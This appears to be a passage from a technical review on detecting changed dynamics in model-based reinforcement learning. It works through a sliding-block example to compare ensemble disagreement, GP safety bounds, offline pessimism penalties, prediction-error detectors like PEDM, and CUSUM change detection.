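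| 0.5 m/s, wet floor (case B) | 0.0009 m/s | 0.049 m/s |
| Case B after retraining on all 600 pushes | 0.0008 m/s | 0.041 m/s |

Collecting more data fixes this only slowly. With 500 old and 500 new samples, the error is still about 0.025 m/s. It would take about 375,000 wet pushes, more than five hours at 20 per second, to bring the error within two standard deviations. A model trained on only the 100 wet pushes would have a standard deviation of 0.002 m/s and an error of roughly that size.

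Contradictory samples make the ensemble members disagree only slightly more. Refitting the noise level to the pooled data raises it from 0.020 to 0.027 m/s, because the fitted line runs between two groups of outcomes. The standard deviation of the prediction is then 0.0011 m/s, slightly above its old value and still far below the error. Flexible networks behave similarly. When an input has conflicting outcomes, predicting their average minimises squared error, so all the members approach that average and the conflict raises the estimated noise.

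The same thing happens if the original log mixed the two floors. If half of its 500 pushes had been on a wet floor, the model would have learned a noise level of 0.032 m/s, and its prediction would be about 0.025 m/s off on either floor, with a standard deviation of only 0.0014 m/s. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026), a paper on training driving policies, acknowledges a related weakness in its own ensemble. The ensemble's members predict only what the car can observe, so they may agree despite uncertainty about a hidden vehicle if the visible part of the scene is easy to predict.

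Work on offline learning treats falling disagreement as an improvement. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that wider data coverage reduces epistemic uncertainty. That reduction is justified if the same dynamics produced all the data. But the variance formula depends on the number of samples and where they lie, so an old push on the dry floor has the same weight as a new push on the wet floor.

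### Safety bounds with a Gaussian process

This matters more because many methods use disagreement to decide which actions are allowed, not only as a diagnostic. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) is an influential example. Its method starts with a cautious controller known to be safe near a target state, then collects data and improves the controller without leaving the region from which the system can return to the target.

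To certify such a region, they use a *Lyapunov function* $v$, which works like the height of a ball in a bowl. If every step lowers $v$, the system must end up at the bottom. The next state is uncertain, so they require the highest plausible value of $v$ after a step to be lower than its value before the step. What counts as plausible depends on an assumption about the model. After $n$ measurements, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true dynamics $f$ must satisfy

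$$\| f(x,u) - \mu_n(x,u) \|_1 \le \beta_n\, \sigma_n(x,u)$$

for every state $x$, action $u$ and $n$, where $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$ are the model's prediction and its uncertainty, and $\beta_n$ is a scaling factor. They show that a GP satisfies this if the unknown part of the dynamics is smooth enough for the kernel. One function $f$ serves for all $n$, so the guarantee assumes that the dynamics never change.

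Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum, using a prior model that underestimated the mass and ignored friction. The GP learned the model's error from data. After 50 data points the certified region had grown, and the pendulum never fell. So the method can correct a wrong model, as long as the true dynamics don't change while it learns. They fixed $\beta_n$ at 2 because the theoretical bounds were too conservative.

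With $\beta = 2$, the bound for the block is ±0.0018 m/s at the centre of the data and ±0.014 m/s in case A, so it widens at the novel speed, as it should. On the wet floor it stays at ±0.0018 m/s, although the model is off by 0.049 m/s. Suppose the block must stay below 0.6 m/s and is moving at 0.55 m/s. According to the dry-floor model, a push of 7.7 N would bring it to at most 0.599 m/s (ignoring random noise), so the safety check passes. On the wet floor, the same push brings it to about 0.64 m/s.

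Increasing $\beta$ does not solve the problem. To cover the error in case B, $\beta$ would have to be about 55, which would widen the bound in case A to ±0.37 m/s per step. With a bound that wide, the controller could do almost nothing at unfamiliar speeds.

Two other features of the method make it harder to correct the model after a change in dynamics. For their analysis, Berkenkamp and colleagues intersect each new confidence interval with all the earlier ones, so that a state-action pair once certified as safe stays certified. An interval can therefore never widen. They also collect new measurements where the interval is widest, which is sensible under fixed dynamics. After a spill, this rule sends the block to unusual speeds and forces and leaves the familiar pushes, which the model now mispredicts, for last.

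The intersection can incidentally reveal changed dynamics. For the block's change of speed, the interval from the original log runs from 0.0012 to 0.0048 m/s, and the one after pooling 100 wet pushes runs from about 0.0095 to 0.0128 m/s, so they don't overlap. If $f$ were fixed, this should almost never happen, so an empty intersection would be good evidence of changed dynamics. That evidence comes from the shift in the measured outcomes, not from the widths of the intervals, which are nearly the same.

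Recent methods still assume that the model's error stays within a multiple of its own uncertainty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) keeps the agent safe with a shield that uses a backup controller, and its safety theorem requires this bound to hold for the GP.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the interval with many dynamics functions sampled from the GP. It enforces the safety constraints on all of them, on the reasoning that with enough samples at least one will be close to the true dynamics. For the block, the samples' predictions at 0.5 m/s would fall within a few thousandths of a metre per second of the dry-floor prediction, so no practical number of samples would include the wet floor. The method also updates its GP after each episode on all the data from earlier episodes, and pooling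 data this way left the block's model 0.041 m/s off.

### Pessimism penalties in offline learning

Offline methods use uncertainty to discourage a policy from exploiting errors in the model. *MOReL* treats a state-action pair as unknown if the largest gap between ensemble members' predictions exceeds a threshold, and it ends any simulated run that reaches such a pair. *DT²* (2026) reimplements *MOReL* for comparison and sets the threshold from the mean and standard deviation of the disagreement on the training transitions, with a multiplier of five.

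We can apply a similar rule to the block, using the standard deviation from the straight-line formula as the measure of disagreement. Its average over the training pushes is 0.0015 m/s, and a threshold five standard deviations above that is 0.0038 m/s. Under a 6 N push, the unknown region then begins at about 1.3 m/s, and case A is well inside it. Disagreement in case B is below the training average, so a simulated run would continue through it.

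MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward and lets the run continue. The policy trains on

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Yu and colleagues prove that the return under this reward is a lower bound on the true return, provided that $u(s,a)$ is at least as large as the distance between the learned dynamics and the real ones at every state-action pair. No one can check that condition without knowing the real dynamics, so they substitute a heuristic. People often describe it as disagreement, but it is the largest noise level $\sigma_i$ that any member outputs.

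If a network had learned its noise perfectly, it would output 0.02 m/s for every push, at familiar and novel speeds alike. A penalty based on that output would be constant and wouldn't steer the policy away from anything. Real networks extrapolate imperfectly, and taking the maximum over the members picks up their largest errors, so the heuristic often rises outside the data. Before any retraining, the learned noise depends only on the state and action, so the wet floor doesn't change it. After retraining on both floors, it would rise by about a third, a larger relative response than that of disagreement.

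The experiments show that the penalty helps with novel states. Yu and colleagues took data from two simulated robots that had learned to run forwards, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. They then rewarded HalfCheetah for jumping and Ant for running at a 30-degree angle.

| Task | Best run in the data | Same base method, no penalty | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping | 1,809 | 2,971 | 4,017 |
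| Running at 30° | 2,312 | 14 | 2,531 |

The physics was the same in the data and in the tests, so these results concern covariate shift only. Even under covariate shift, MOPO failed when the new direction was 60 or 90 degrees. On one standard dataset, which mixed expert and mediocre runs of a hopping robot, it scored 24, while the method without the penalty scored 56.

Yu and colleagues also tried other penalties. Ensemble disagreement did about as well as the learned noise on the standard datasets and worse on the two new tasks. The model's true prediction error, which they took from the simulator as an upper benchmark, did slightly better than most of the alternatives. It is the only penalty they compared that would grow on a wet floor, because the others don't use the real next state.

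Later offline work largely keeps these estimators. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the maximum learned standard deviation for policies that then learn from live interaction. If the dynamics changed after the data was logged but before live learning began, its initial risk estimates would come from the old dynamics. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits simulated runs to a "sufficiently certain" set of state-action pairs, using thresholds based on the model's own training data. State-action pairs on the wet floor at 0.5 m/s would be in that set.

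*MOBODY* (2025), a method for changed dynamics, also penalises disagreement. It learns a policy for one set of dynamics with the help of data from another, and subtracts from the reward the largest standard deviation among the predictions of seven models. The penalty only has to mark where the new model has too little data, not detect the change, because the designer already knows that the dynamics differ and which data came from each.

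### How well disagreement tracks error when the dynamics stay the same

The straight-line formula suggests that disagreement should at least be a dependable guide to error at novel states. For learned world models, the evidence is mixed. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) compared five transition models trained from different random starts on top of the same image network, DINOv2. The models predicted how image features of a simulated running robot would change under given actions. The paper tested whether cases with more disagreement also had more error, using rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orderings match and 0 if they are unrelated.

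When the actions came from a policy trained on the task, the correlation was 0.678 (95% interval 0.635 to 0.719). When the actions were random, it was 0.027, with an interval that included zero. In a follow-up, Vakalis varied the starting situation and the actions separately, and the correlation weakened as either became more unusual. These correlations compare cases within each group, so they don't show whether disagreement was higher overall for random actions. If it was, disagreement could still have served as a rough sign of novelty. But it could not identify which of the unfamiliar predictions were worst, and a planner that penalises disagreement relies on that ranking.

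This result comes from one family of models on one simulated robot. In two other families, the correlation between disagreement and error was 0.776 and 0.417 on tests that mixed familiar and less familiar situations. A distance score computed from the models' features tracked error less well on the same tests, with correlations of 0.521 and 0.140. Adding the distance score to disagreement slightly improved the ranking for the five DINOv2-based models and slightly worsened it for both other families.

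One likely reason for the weak correlations is that ensemble members can share errors. All five DINOv2-based models underestimated how much the robot's actions would change its speed, and an error that every model makes in the same direction doesn't add to their disagreement. The models also shared an image network, so any information missing from its features was missing for all of them.

Berger and colleagues found that ensemble disagreement can also fail when a model predicts many steps ahead. They studied the type of world model used in Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from images and train their policies on imagined runs. On four simulated tasks, they trained five additional predictors to measure disagreement and followed imagined runs of 50 steps. Models that predict joint positions and velocities directly tend to become unstable when a run starts from an unfamiliar state, and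 their disagreement rises with the error. In the Dreamer-type models, imagined runs instead drifted back towards familiar latent states, so disagreement fell while the gap between the imagined and actual runs grew. When those familiar states had high rewards, the models overestimated the return. Berger and colleagues caution that their evidence for the drift itself is qualitative.

A model with this flaw could predict that the block, moving at 2 m/s on the dry floor under a steady 6 N push, would slow to 0.5 m/s, although the real block would keep roughly its speed. Over that rollout, the standard deviation of each one-step prediction would fall from 0.0068 to 0.0009 m/s, while the error in the predicted speed would grow to 1.5 m/s.

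## What does prediction error reveal, and what does it miss?

Prediction error responds to changed dynamics because it compares the model's prediction with what the block did. Unlike novelty scores and ensemble disagreement, it depends on the block's actual next speed, which the wet floor changes. It can be computed only after the step, so a planner can't use it to screen candidate pushes.

### Residuals and likelihoods

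The *residual* is the observed next state minus the predicted one. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the noise gives the *standardised residual*:

$$r_t = s_{t+1} - \hat s_{t+1}, \qquad z_t = \frac{r_t}{\sigma}.$$

If the model is right, the standardised residual $z_t$ has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. On the wet floor the block gains 0.049 m/s more per step than the dry-floor model predicts, whatever its speed and the force on it. With noise of 0.02 m/s, $z_t$ therefore has a mean of 2.45 at every step. An alarm that goes off whenever $z_t$ is more than 1.96 from zero would go off on 5% of dry steps and 69% of wet ones. The size of the residual has an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.5 for every novelty score.

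A probabilistic model predicts a distribution over next states, and the *negative log-likelihood* measures how improbable the observed outcome was under it. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

$$-\log p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) = \frac{(s_{t+1}-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log\sigma + \tfrac12\log 2\pi .$$

The first term is half the squared standardised residual. It averages 0.5 on the dry floor and 3.5 on the wet one, while the other two terms don't change. The rise of 3.0 nats equals the conditional term that the chain rule gave for case B. So each step's likelihood score gives a noisy measurement of the part of the shift that novelty scores leave out.

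### PEDM

The best-known detector of this kind is the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM). Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) built it to monitor a trained policy in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. They run the policy for 50 episodes in the normal environment, fit the model on 90% of the data and keep the rest to set an alarm threshold. The model is an ensemble of five networks, each trained on its own bootstrap sample. Like MOPO's networks, they output a normal distribution over the next state.

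At each step of deployment, PEDM draws 200 possible next states from each network's distribution, 1,000 in all. It then computes the mean squared error between each sample and the real next state. The anomaly score is the smallest of these errors, so a single sample close to the real state is enough for a transition to count as normal. Haider and colleagues also tried the mean, the median and the maximum, and found that the minimum worked best in all their scenarios.

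They chose samples over the likelihood itself because, with many coordinates, even ordinary outcomes have very low likelihood, and tiny prediction errors can change it a lot. In their tests, scoring by likelihood was about as good as sampling on CartPole, which has 5 state coordinates (AUROC 0.95 against 0.96), but worse on HalfCheetah, which has 23 (0.84 against 0.93). Sampling is weaker with few coordinates, because with enough samples, one will lie close to any outcome. For the block, which has a single coordinate, the nearest of 1,000 samples is typically only 0.0005 m/s from the average wet-floor outcome. That is still about 20 times as far as for the average dry-floor outcome, so the score would work, but its values would be very small.

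To test changed physics, Haider and colleagues made one change at a random moment in each episode. They scaled the robot's body mass, scaled or offset its actions, added noise to the actions, or applied an outside force. Severe changes altered the original values by up to 100%, and minor ones by 1%.

| AUROC, averaged over the five changes | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
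| Severe: PEDM | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Severe: nearest-neighbour distance of whole transitions | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Severe: spread of PEDM's samples, ignoring the outcome | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Minor: PEDM | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

The third row uses the same networks as the first but leaves out the comparison with the real next state. On CartPole and Reacher, this lowers the detector's score from at least 0.90 to chance. Haider and colleagues suspect that the networks often make similar, overconfident mistakes on anomalous states. CartPole is the most informative case because the policy kept correcting the disturbance and lost only 2% of its reward. The robot stayed among familiar states, which give density and distance scores little evidence of a change, but its actions clearly had the wrong effects. PEDM also takes the action as an input, unlike RIQN, the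 older prediction-error detector by Danesh and Fern, which scored 0.55 on the same test.

None of the detectors found the minor changes, which Haider and colleagues accept because the policy's reward hardly changed. For the block, a 1% increase in mass shifts the standardised residual by only 0.07 under a 6 N push. But a large change can also leave the reward unaffected, and Haider and colleagues acknowledge such hidden cases but exclude them from their tests.

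Haider and colleagues tested faulty sensors separately, on Danesh and Fern's benchmark of seven simulated tasks. These faults leave the physics unchanged, but successive readings no longer follow one another as the model predicts. PEDM scored at least 0.99 when random noise was added to the readings and between 0.87 and 1.00 when a sensor shut down. Slow sensor drift was much harder to detect, and PEDM scored only 0.57 on CartPole, 0.63 on Walker and 0.65 on HalfCheetah. Averaged over the sensor faults, PEDM scored higher than RIQN's published results on three of the seven tasks and lower on four. That comparison is weak because they could not reproduce RIQN's results.

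Drift is hard to detect partly because the model predicts one step at a time. If the block's speed sensor suddenly reads 0.1 m/s too high, the residual is 5 standard deviations at that step, then returns to normal because the old and new readings contain the same error. If the sensor instead drifts by 0.001 m/s per step, the residual shifts by only 0.05 standard deviations at each step, though the reading is also off by 0.1 m/s after 100 steps.

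Haider and colleagues tried setting PEDM's alarm threshold at the highest score on the held-out normal data. This balanced hits and false alarms well on CartPole, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.92, but poorly on HalfCheetah (0.60), where the average normal score was a better threshold (0.83). They attribute this to the longer HalfCheetah episodes, which supplied 5,000 validation steps, compared with 750 for Reacher. The maximum of a larger sample tends to be larger. Among 750 dry-floor steps of the block, the largest standardised residual is typically about 3.3, and 19% of wet-floor steps exceed it. Among 5,000 dry-floor steps, the largest is about 3.8, and only 9% of wet-floor steps exceed it. When the threshold is the maximum normal score, collecting more validation data therefore makes the detector less sensitive, which is a good reason to use a fixed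 percentile instead.

### A limit that comes from the model itself

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, try to avoid choosing a threshold because, they argue, tuning one requires some idea of which changes to expect. Their detector uses the world model from DreamerV2, which keeps a summary $h_t$ of the past and forms two estimates of the current latent state $z_t$. The first, $p(z_t \mid h_t)$, is a prediction from the past alone, and the second, $p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$, also uses the new image $x_t$. The KL divergence between the two serves as the residual, since it measures how far the image shifts the model's estimate from its prediction.

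The limit comes from running the same networks with an empty history $h_0$. The detector reports no change as long as

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_t)\big] \;\le\; D_{\text{KL}}\big[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_0)\big] - D_{\text{KL}}\big[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_0,x_t)\big].$$

The first term on the right is the distance from the full estimate to a guess made with no information, and the second is the distance to a guess made from the image alone. Their difference is how much the image contributes without any history. In normal operation, the left side is small because the past predicts the image well, and the right side is large because the image is informative. When something changes, the left side grows. The right side can also shrink, because the networks may handle an unfamiliar image badly. If it falls below zero, the alarm always goes off, because the left side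 is a divergence and can't be negative.

The sliding block shows how this limit depends on the training data. Suppose the history predicts the speed with a standard deviation of 0.02 m/s, a camera measures it equally well, and without either, the model's prediction has the standard deviation of the training speeds, 0.2 m/s. With normal distributions, the inequality fails when the predicted and measured speeds differ by more than about 0.056 m/s, which happens on 5% of dry steps and 40% of wet ones. If the training speeds had been spread ten times as widely, the limit would rise to about 0.083 m/s, and only 12% of wet steps would exceed it. So the method has a threshold that nobody sets by hand, and it depends on how varied the training was, which has no obvious connection with how large a change matters.

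Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the method on Atari games, simulated robots seen through a camera and small grid worlds. In the unchanged environments, it raised false alarms on at most 1% of steps, while RIQN's rate on the Atari games was between 17% and 43%, even though they had tuned RIQN for each game. Detection was nearly perfect for several Atari changes, such as invisible or recoloured cars, but those alter the picture and would probably stand out to a novelty score as well. Changes to the robots' physics come closer to the wet floor, and there the results were uneven:

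| Changed physics | AUROC, lower value | AUROC, higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, friction | 0.96 | at least 0.99 |
| Humanoid, friction | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Cart-pole, damping | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Quadruped, damping | 0.51 | 0.51 |

RIQN and a detector based on image reconstruction did no better on the quadruped, with scores between 0.42 and 0.49. The choice of world model also matters. On three changes to the Atari game Freeway, the method scored at least 0.98 with DreamerV2 and between 0.68 and 0.88 with a transformer-based world model.

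### Changes that leave the residual small

A change in the dynamics can barely affect the transitions the agent happens to make. Suppose someone puts a 0.2 kg payload on the block. Friction slows a heavier block at the same rate as before, so the extra mass changes only the $F/m$ term, and the size of the shift in the block's motion depends on the force of the push. The alarm rates below again use the threshold of 1.96 and assume the model predicts the dry floor accurately.

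| What changed | Push | Average standardised residual | Steps with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any | 0 | 5% |
| Floor got wet | Any | +2.45 | 69% |
| 0.2 kg payload | 6 N | −0.68 | 10% |
| 0.2 kg payload | 3 N | −0.34 | 6% |
| 0.2 kg payload | None | 0 | 5% |

A detector that accumulates residuals over many steps can pick up the shift at 6 N. But it can't detect the payload while the block is coasting, however much data it collects, because the extra mass has no effect until the block is deliberately pushed.

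Prediction error also misses a change confined to state-action pairs that the agent doesn't visit. If a worn motor falls short only when the controller commands more than 8 N, the fault will never produce an unusual residual while the controller stays between 5 and 7 N. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues tested a fault that scaled a simulated lander's movements only while it fired its main engine, and PEDM's AUROC was 0.636, against 0.927 when the scaling applied at every step. Some of that gap arises because the benchmark labels every step after the onset as anomalous, including those on which the physics was normal. Zollicoffer and colleagues measure delay from the step at which a change first becomes observable, which is a fairer test of a detector. For safety, though, the time before that step also matters, because the agent is relying on a model that is wrong about an action it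 may soon take.

Prediction error can also miss a change when the model's predicted noise is large. Suppose the transition model receives the block's speed but not the force. The force varies by 1 N from push to push, and the model treats that variation as noise, which raises its standard deviation from 0.020 to 0.032 m/s. The wet floor then shifts the standardised residual by 1.5 instead of 2.45. Mittag and colleagues describe this problem for models that leave out the action, whose predicted range can be broad enough to include anomalous outcomes.

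The problem is worse when the model is trained on an even mix of dry-floor and wet-floor data. It then predicts the average of the two floors and more noise, so the residual averages +0.77 standard deviations on the wet floor and −0.77 on the dry one. The residual's size has the same distribution on both floors, so its AUROC for detecting a move from one to the other is 0.5. The average sign still differs, but squared error and likelihood discard it.

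A one-step score can completely miss a change in how noise is correlated over time. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) trained policies in environments with random noise that was independent from step to step. At a random moment in each test episode, they made the noise depend on its own earlier values while keeping its magnitude the same. PEDM scored 0.51 and 0.50 on a signal that contained only noise. It averaged 0.59 when the noise was in the observations and 0.57 when it acted on the states. The main exception was Reacher, a robot arm, where PEDM scored between 0.81 and 0.87 when the observation noise depended on its value one step before.

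A change in how the noise is correlated over time can matter a great deal even if each residual has the same distribution as before. Suppose the block's noise keeps its standard deviation of 0.02 m/s. If the noise is independent from step to step, the random part of the block's speed has a standard deviation of 0.09 m/s after one second of pushing. If each step's noise has a correlation of 0.95 with the last, the errors tend to add up in one direction and the standard deviation is 0.34 m/s. This correlation can't be detected from a single transition, but it produces runs of residuals with the same sign, so Nasvytis and colleagues propose scoring windows of recent observations.

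### One residual, several causes

Even a large and steady residual doesn't identify what changed. If the motor delivers only 80% of the commanded force, the block's change of speed is

$$0.05\left(\frac{0.8\,F}{2} - \mu g\right) = 0.05\left(\frac{F}{2.5} - \mu g\right),$$

which is the formula for a healthy motor pushing a 2.5 kg block. The two agree at every speed and for every commanded force, so neither more data nor cleverer choices of push can separate them if speed and commanded force are all the system records. Under a 6 N push, both shift the standardised residual by −1.5.

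Prediction error can distinguish higher friction from a heavy block or a weak motor only if the force varies. At 6 N, raising the friction coefficient from 0.30 to 0.36 gives an error of −1.5, the same as the other two changes. At 7 N, friction still gives −1.5, but the heavy block and the weak motor give −1.75. A controller that always pushes with about 6 N would never collect the data needed to tell friction apart from the other two.

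This ambiguity doesn't affect planning, which requires only correct predictions. A model corrected to assume a 2.5 kg block predicts the weak motor's effects perfectly. But a maintenance crew deciding whether to unload the block or replace the motor needs another measurement, such as the block's weight.

### Large errors when nothing has changed

Some states are hard to predict even in the environment where the model trained. Suppose the block crosses a seam between floor tiles on one step in twenty, at times that can't be predicted from the state, and each seam slows it by 0.1 m/s. If the noise level is still set at 0.02 m/s, each seam produces a residual of about −5 standard deviations, although the seams were also there during training. A model that learns its noise level from data with seams in it estimates about 0.030 m/s. Each seam's residual is then about −3.2 standard deviations,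 which still sets off the alarm, while the wet floor's shift shrinks from 2.45 to 1.7. Widening the predicted noise reduces false alarms but makes real changes harder to detect.

Robots meet the equivalent of seams when a foot strikes the ground, and such events tend to cluster at certain points in a task. Mittag and colleagues observed that errors of learned models often rise late in an episode, near contacts and at the end. They labelled the last two thirds of fault-free runs as anomalous, and found that 8 of 15 detectors, including PEDM, significantly separated those steps from the earlier ones. One remedy they tested standardises the score a second time, using its mean and spread at the same timestep in clean runs. This suits a robot that starts every episode in roughly the same way, but it would not help with a block pushed back and forth all day, which has no fixed schedule.

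At novel states, a large residual may also come from bad extrapolation. A neural network trained only on the slow dry-floor pushes might happen to predict the wet-floor gain of 0.052 m/s for a 6 N push at 2 m/s. On the dry floor, the standardised residual would then average −2.45, as strong a signal as the spill in case B, although the floor hasn't changed. On the wet floor it would average zero, so the real change would go undetected.

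PEDM uses the smallest prediction error among samples from its five networks. Where the networks disagree, their samples cover a wide range, so one is more likely to land near the actual outcome. This prevents some false alarms at unfamiliar speeds, but it also makes a wet floor harder to detect at those speeds.

Zollicoffer and colleagues encountered the false-alarm problem in a grid world. They trained an agent to walk from the left side of a small map, through a door, to a goal on the right. Then they disabled the goal and counted only transitions involving it as changed. Their detector's accuracy was 0.49. It also raised alarms when the agent saw the door from the far side. That view had always been possible, but the trained policy had no reason to seek it out. When they trained the agent from both sides of the map, accuracy rose to 0.91. They leave open whether the original alarms at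 the door were mistakes, since the view was new to the model even though the door hadn't changed.

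## How long does it take to notice a change?

A single residual is rarely enough to tell whether the floor has changed. The alarm that detects 69% of wet steps also gives a false alarm about once a second on a dry floor. If an operator will accept only one false alarm per 10,000 steps, or roughly one every eight minutes, the threshold for a shift in a known direction has to rise from 1.96 to 3.72 standard deviations. Only 10% of wet-floor residuals exceed that, so the alarm takes about 10 steps on average to detect the wet floor. With the 0.2 kg payload and a 6 N push, it takes about 840 steps, or 42 seconds. In *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, Halme and Koivunen (2026) trace this kind of test to Shewhart's work on industrial quality control and note that it can be very slow to find small changes because it ignores all earlier observations.

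### Adding up the evidence

In 1954, E. S. Page proposed accumulating the evidence from successive observations. His algorithm, *CUSUM* (short for cumulative sum), needs two transition laws: the old one, $p_0$, and the one that would hold after the change, $p_1$. After each step it computes the log-likelihood ratio

$$\ell_t = \log\frac{p_1(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{p_0(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)},$$

which is positive when the new law explains the outcome better. It adds this to a running sum, but resets the sum to zero whenever it would go negative:

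$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + \ell_t), \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

The alarm goes off when $W_t$ exceeds a threshold $b$.

For the block, let $d$ be the shift that the change causes in the standardised residual $z_t$. The ratio then simplifies to $\ell_t = d\,z_t - d^2/2$, which for the wet floor is $2.45\,z_t - 3.0$. It averages −3.0 on the dry floor and +3.0 on the wet one. Here is an example with a threshold of 9.2, in which the floor gets wet before the fourth step:

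| Step | Floor | Standardised residual | Log-likelihood ratio | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | 0.4 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 2 | Dry | −0.9 | −5.2 | 0 |
| 3 | Dry | 1.5 | +0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | Wet | 2.1 | +2.1 | 2.8 |
| 5 | Wet | 3.0 | +4.4 | 7.2 |
| 6 | Wet | 2.6 | +3.4 | 10.5 (alarm) |

None of these residuals would have set off the single-step alarm at 3.72. Without the reset, the sum would fall to about −3,000 after 1,000 dry steps and then take about 1,000 wet steps to climb back to zero.

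### The bound on delay

Let $\gamma$ be the average number of steps before a false alarm when nothing changes. A threshold of $b = \ln\gamma$ guarantees at least that many. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, when false alarms are rare, the worst-case average delay of any detector is at least about

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{D_{\text{KL}}(p_1 \,\|\, p_0)},$$

and that CUSUM achieves this. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the bound to language models, explains it as a budget: each observation after the change supplies $D_{\text{KL}}$ nats of evidence on average, and the detector needs $\ln\gamma$ nats before it can stop.

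The classical result assumes independent observations. *Quickest Change Point Detection with Measurements over a Lossy Link* (2025) uses Lai's generalisation of that result to derive a bound of similar form for a Markov process. For a transition model, the evidence per step is the conditional term of the chain rule, averaged over the state-action pairs that the agent visits after the change. The delay therefore depends on what the agent does as well as on what changed.

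With one false alarm per 10,000 steps, the budget is 9.2 nats. With one per day, or 1.7 million steps, it is 14.4.

| Change | Push | Nats per step | Delay, one false alarm per 10,000 steps | Delay, one false alarm per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet floor | Any | 3.0 | 3 steps (0.15 s) | 5 steps |
| 0.2 kg payload | 10 N | 0.65 | 14 steps (0.7 s) | 22 steps |
| 0.2 kg payload | 6 N | 0.23 | 40 steps (2 s) | 62 steps |
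| 0.2 kg payload | 3 N | 0.058 | 160 steps (8 s) | 250 steps |
| 0.02 kg payload | 6 N | 0.0028 | 3,300 steps (2.8 min) | 5,200 steps |
| Any payload | None | 0 | Never | Never |

The delay grows only with the logarithm of $\gamma$, so making false alarms 170 times rarer lengthens it by just over half. The formula is an approximation. A threshold of $\ln\gamma$ is somewhat stricter than necessary, and tuning it by simulation to give exactly one false alarm per 10,000 steps would cut the 40-step delay to about 30.

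Accumulation also amplifies small, steady errors in the model. At 2 m/s on the dry floor, the straight-line model is typically off by about 0.007 m/s, or 0.34 standard deviations of the noise, which is half the shift from the 0.2 kg payload. If the error has the same sign as the payload's effect, a CUSUM tuned to detect that payload no longer tends to fall back to zero, and it raises a false alarm about every 200 steps instead of every 10,000. These false alarms signal a change in mass when only the speed is novel. The 0.02 kg payload is too small to detect even at familiar speeds, since it shifts the block's motion by 0.0015 m/s per step and the model's typical error there is 0.0009 m/s.

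### When the alarm comes too late

Suppose the block must stay below 0.6 m/s and is moving at 0.5 m/s under a steady 6 N push when the floor gets wet. It reaches 0.604 m/s after two steps, but the alarm typically comes on the third or fourth. Shortening the delay to one step would leave a budget of only 3 nats and cause a false alarm about every 20 steps, or once a second. The payload is worse in one respect, because over 40 steps the block slows from 0.5 to about 0.07 m/s under the same push.

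Better sensors can shorten this delay. Halving the noise quadruples the evidence per step, which would reveal the 0.2 kg payload in 10 steps. A better detector can't fix the problem, because the bound applies to every detector. Without better sensors, the controller has to be safe during the delay. For example, it could keep the block far enough below its speed limit to allow for at least three or four steps of unexpected acceleration. It could also take a minor precaution, such as pushing more gently, when the sum looks suspicious, long before the evidence justifies replacing the model.

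Even after the alarm, the controller still has to learn the new dynamics. *Trivium* (2026) adds the loss from this learning to the loss from detection delay, and its guarantee covers only changes that produce a minimum amount of evidence per step. On the wet floor, when only the friction is unknown, estimating the change of speed to within 0.005 m/s takes about 16 steps, five times as long as detecting the change. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) drops the assumption that changes are detectable and measures the effect of delayed and missed detections by the squared error of the learner's estimates.

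### When the new dynamics are unknown

CUSUM needs the new dynamics specified in advance, and a wrong guess can keep it from detecting the change. Suppose a designer expects the friction coefficient to fall to 0.20, but the floor is only damp and it falls to 0.26. The residuals then average 0.98 standard deviations, and the sum falls by an average of 0.6 nats per step. In general, the sum rises on average only if the true shift is more than half the assumed one.

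One remedy is to run a separate sum for each of several candidate laws, such as a damp floor, a wet floor, a payload and a weak motor, and to raise the alarm when any sum crosses its threshold. With four equally weighted candidates, each threshold must rise by $\ln 4$, or 1.4 nats, to keep the same guarantee against false alarms. That adds six steps to the delay in detecting the payload at 6 N.

The *generalised likelihood ratio* (GLR) test estimates the new law from the data. For the block, it computes

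$$G_t = \max_{k \le t} \frac{\left(\sum_{j=k}^{t} z_j\right)^2}{2\,(t-k+1)}.$$

For each possible starting time $k$, the average residual since $k$ is the best estimate of the shift, and the fraction is the log-likelihood ratio for a shift of that size. The test uses the starting time with the largest ratio. Lorden showed in 1971 that this test also achieves the bound to first order for a broad family of distributions, including normal distributions with a shifted mean, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work. The test's drawback is the computation needed to recheck every possible starting time at each step.

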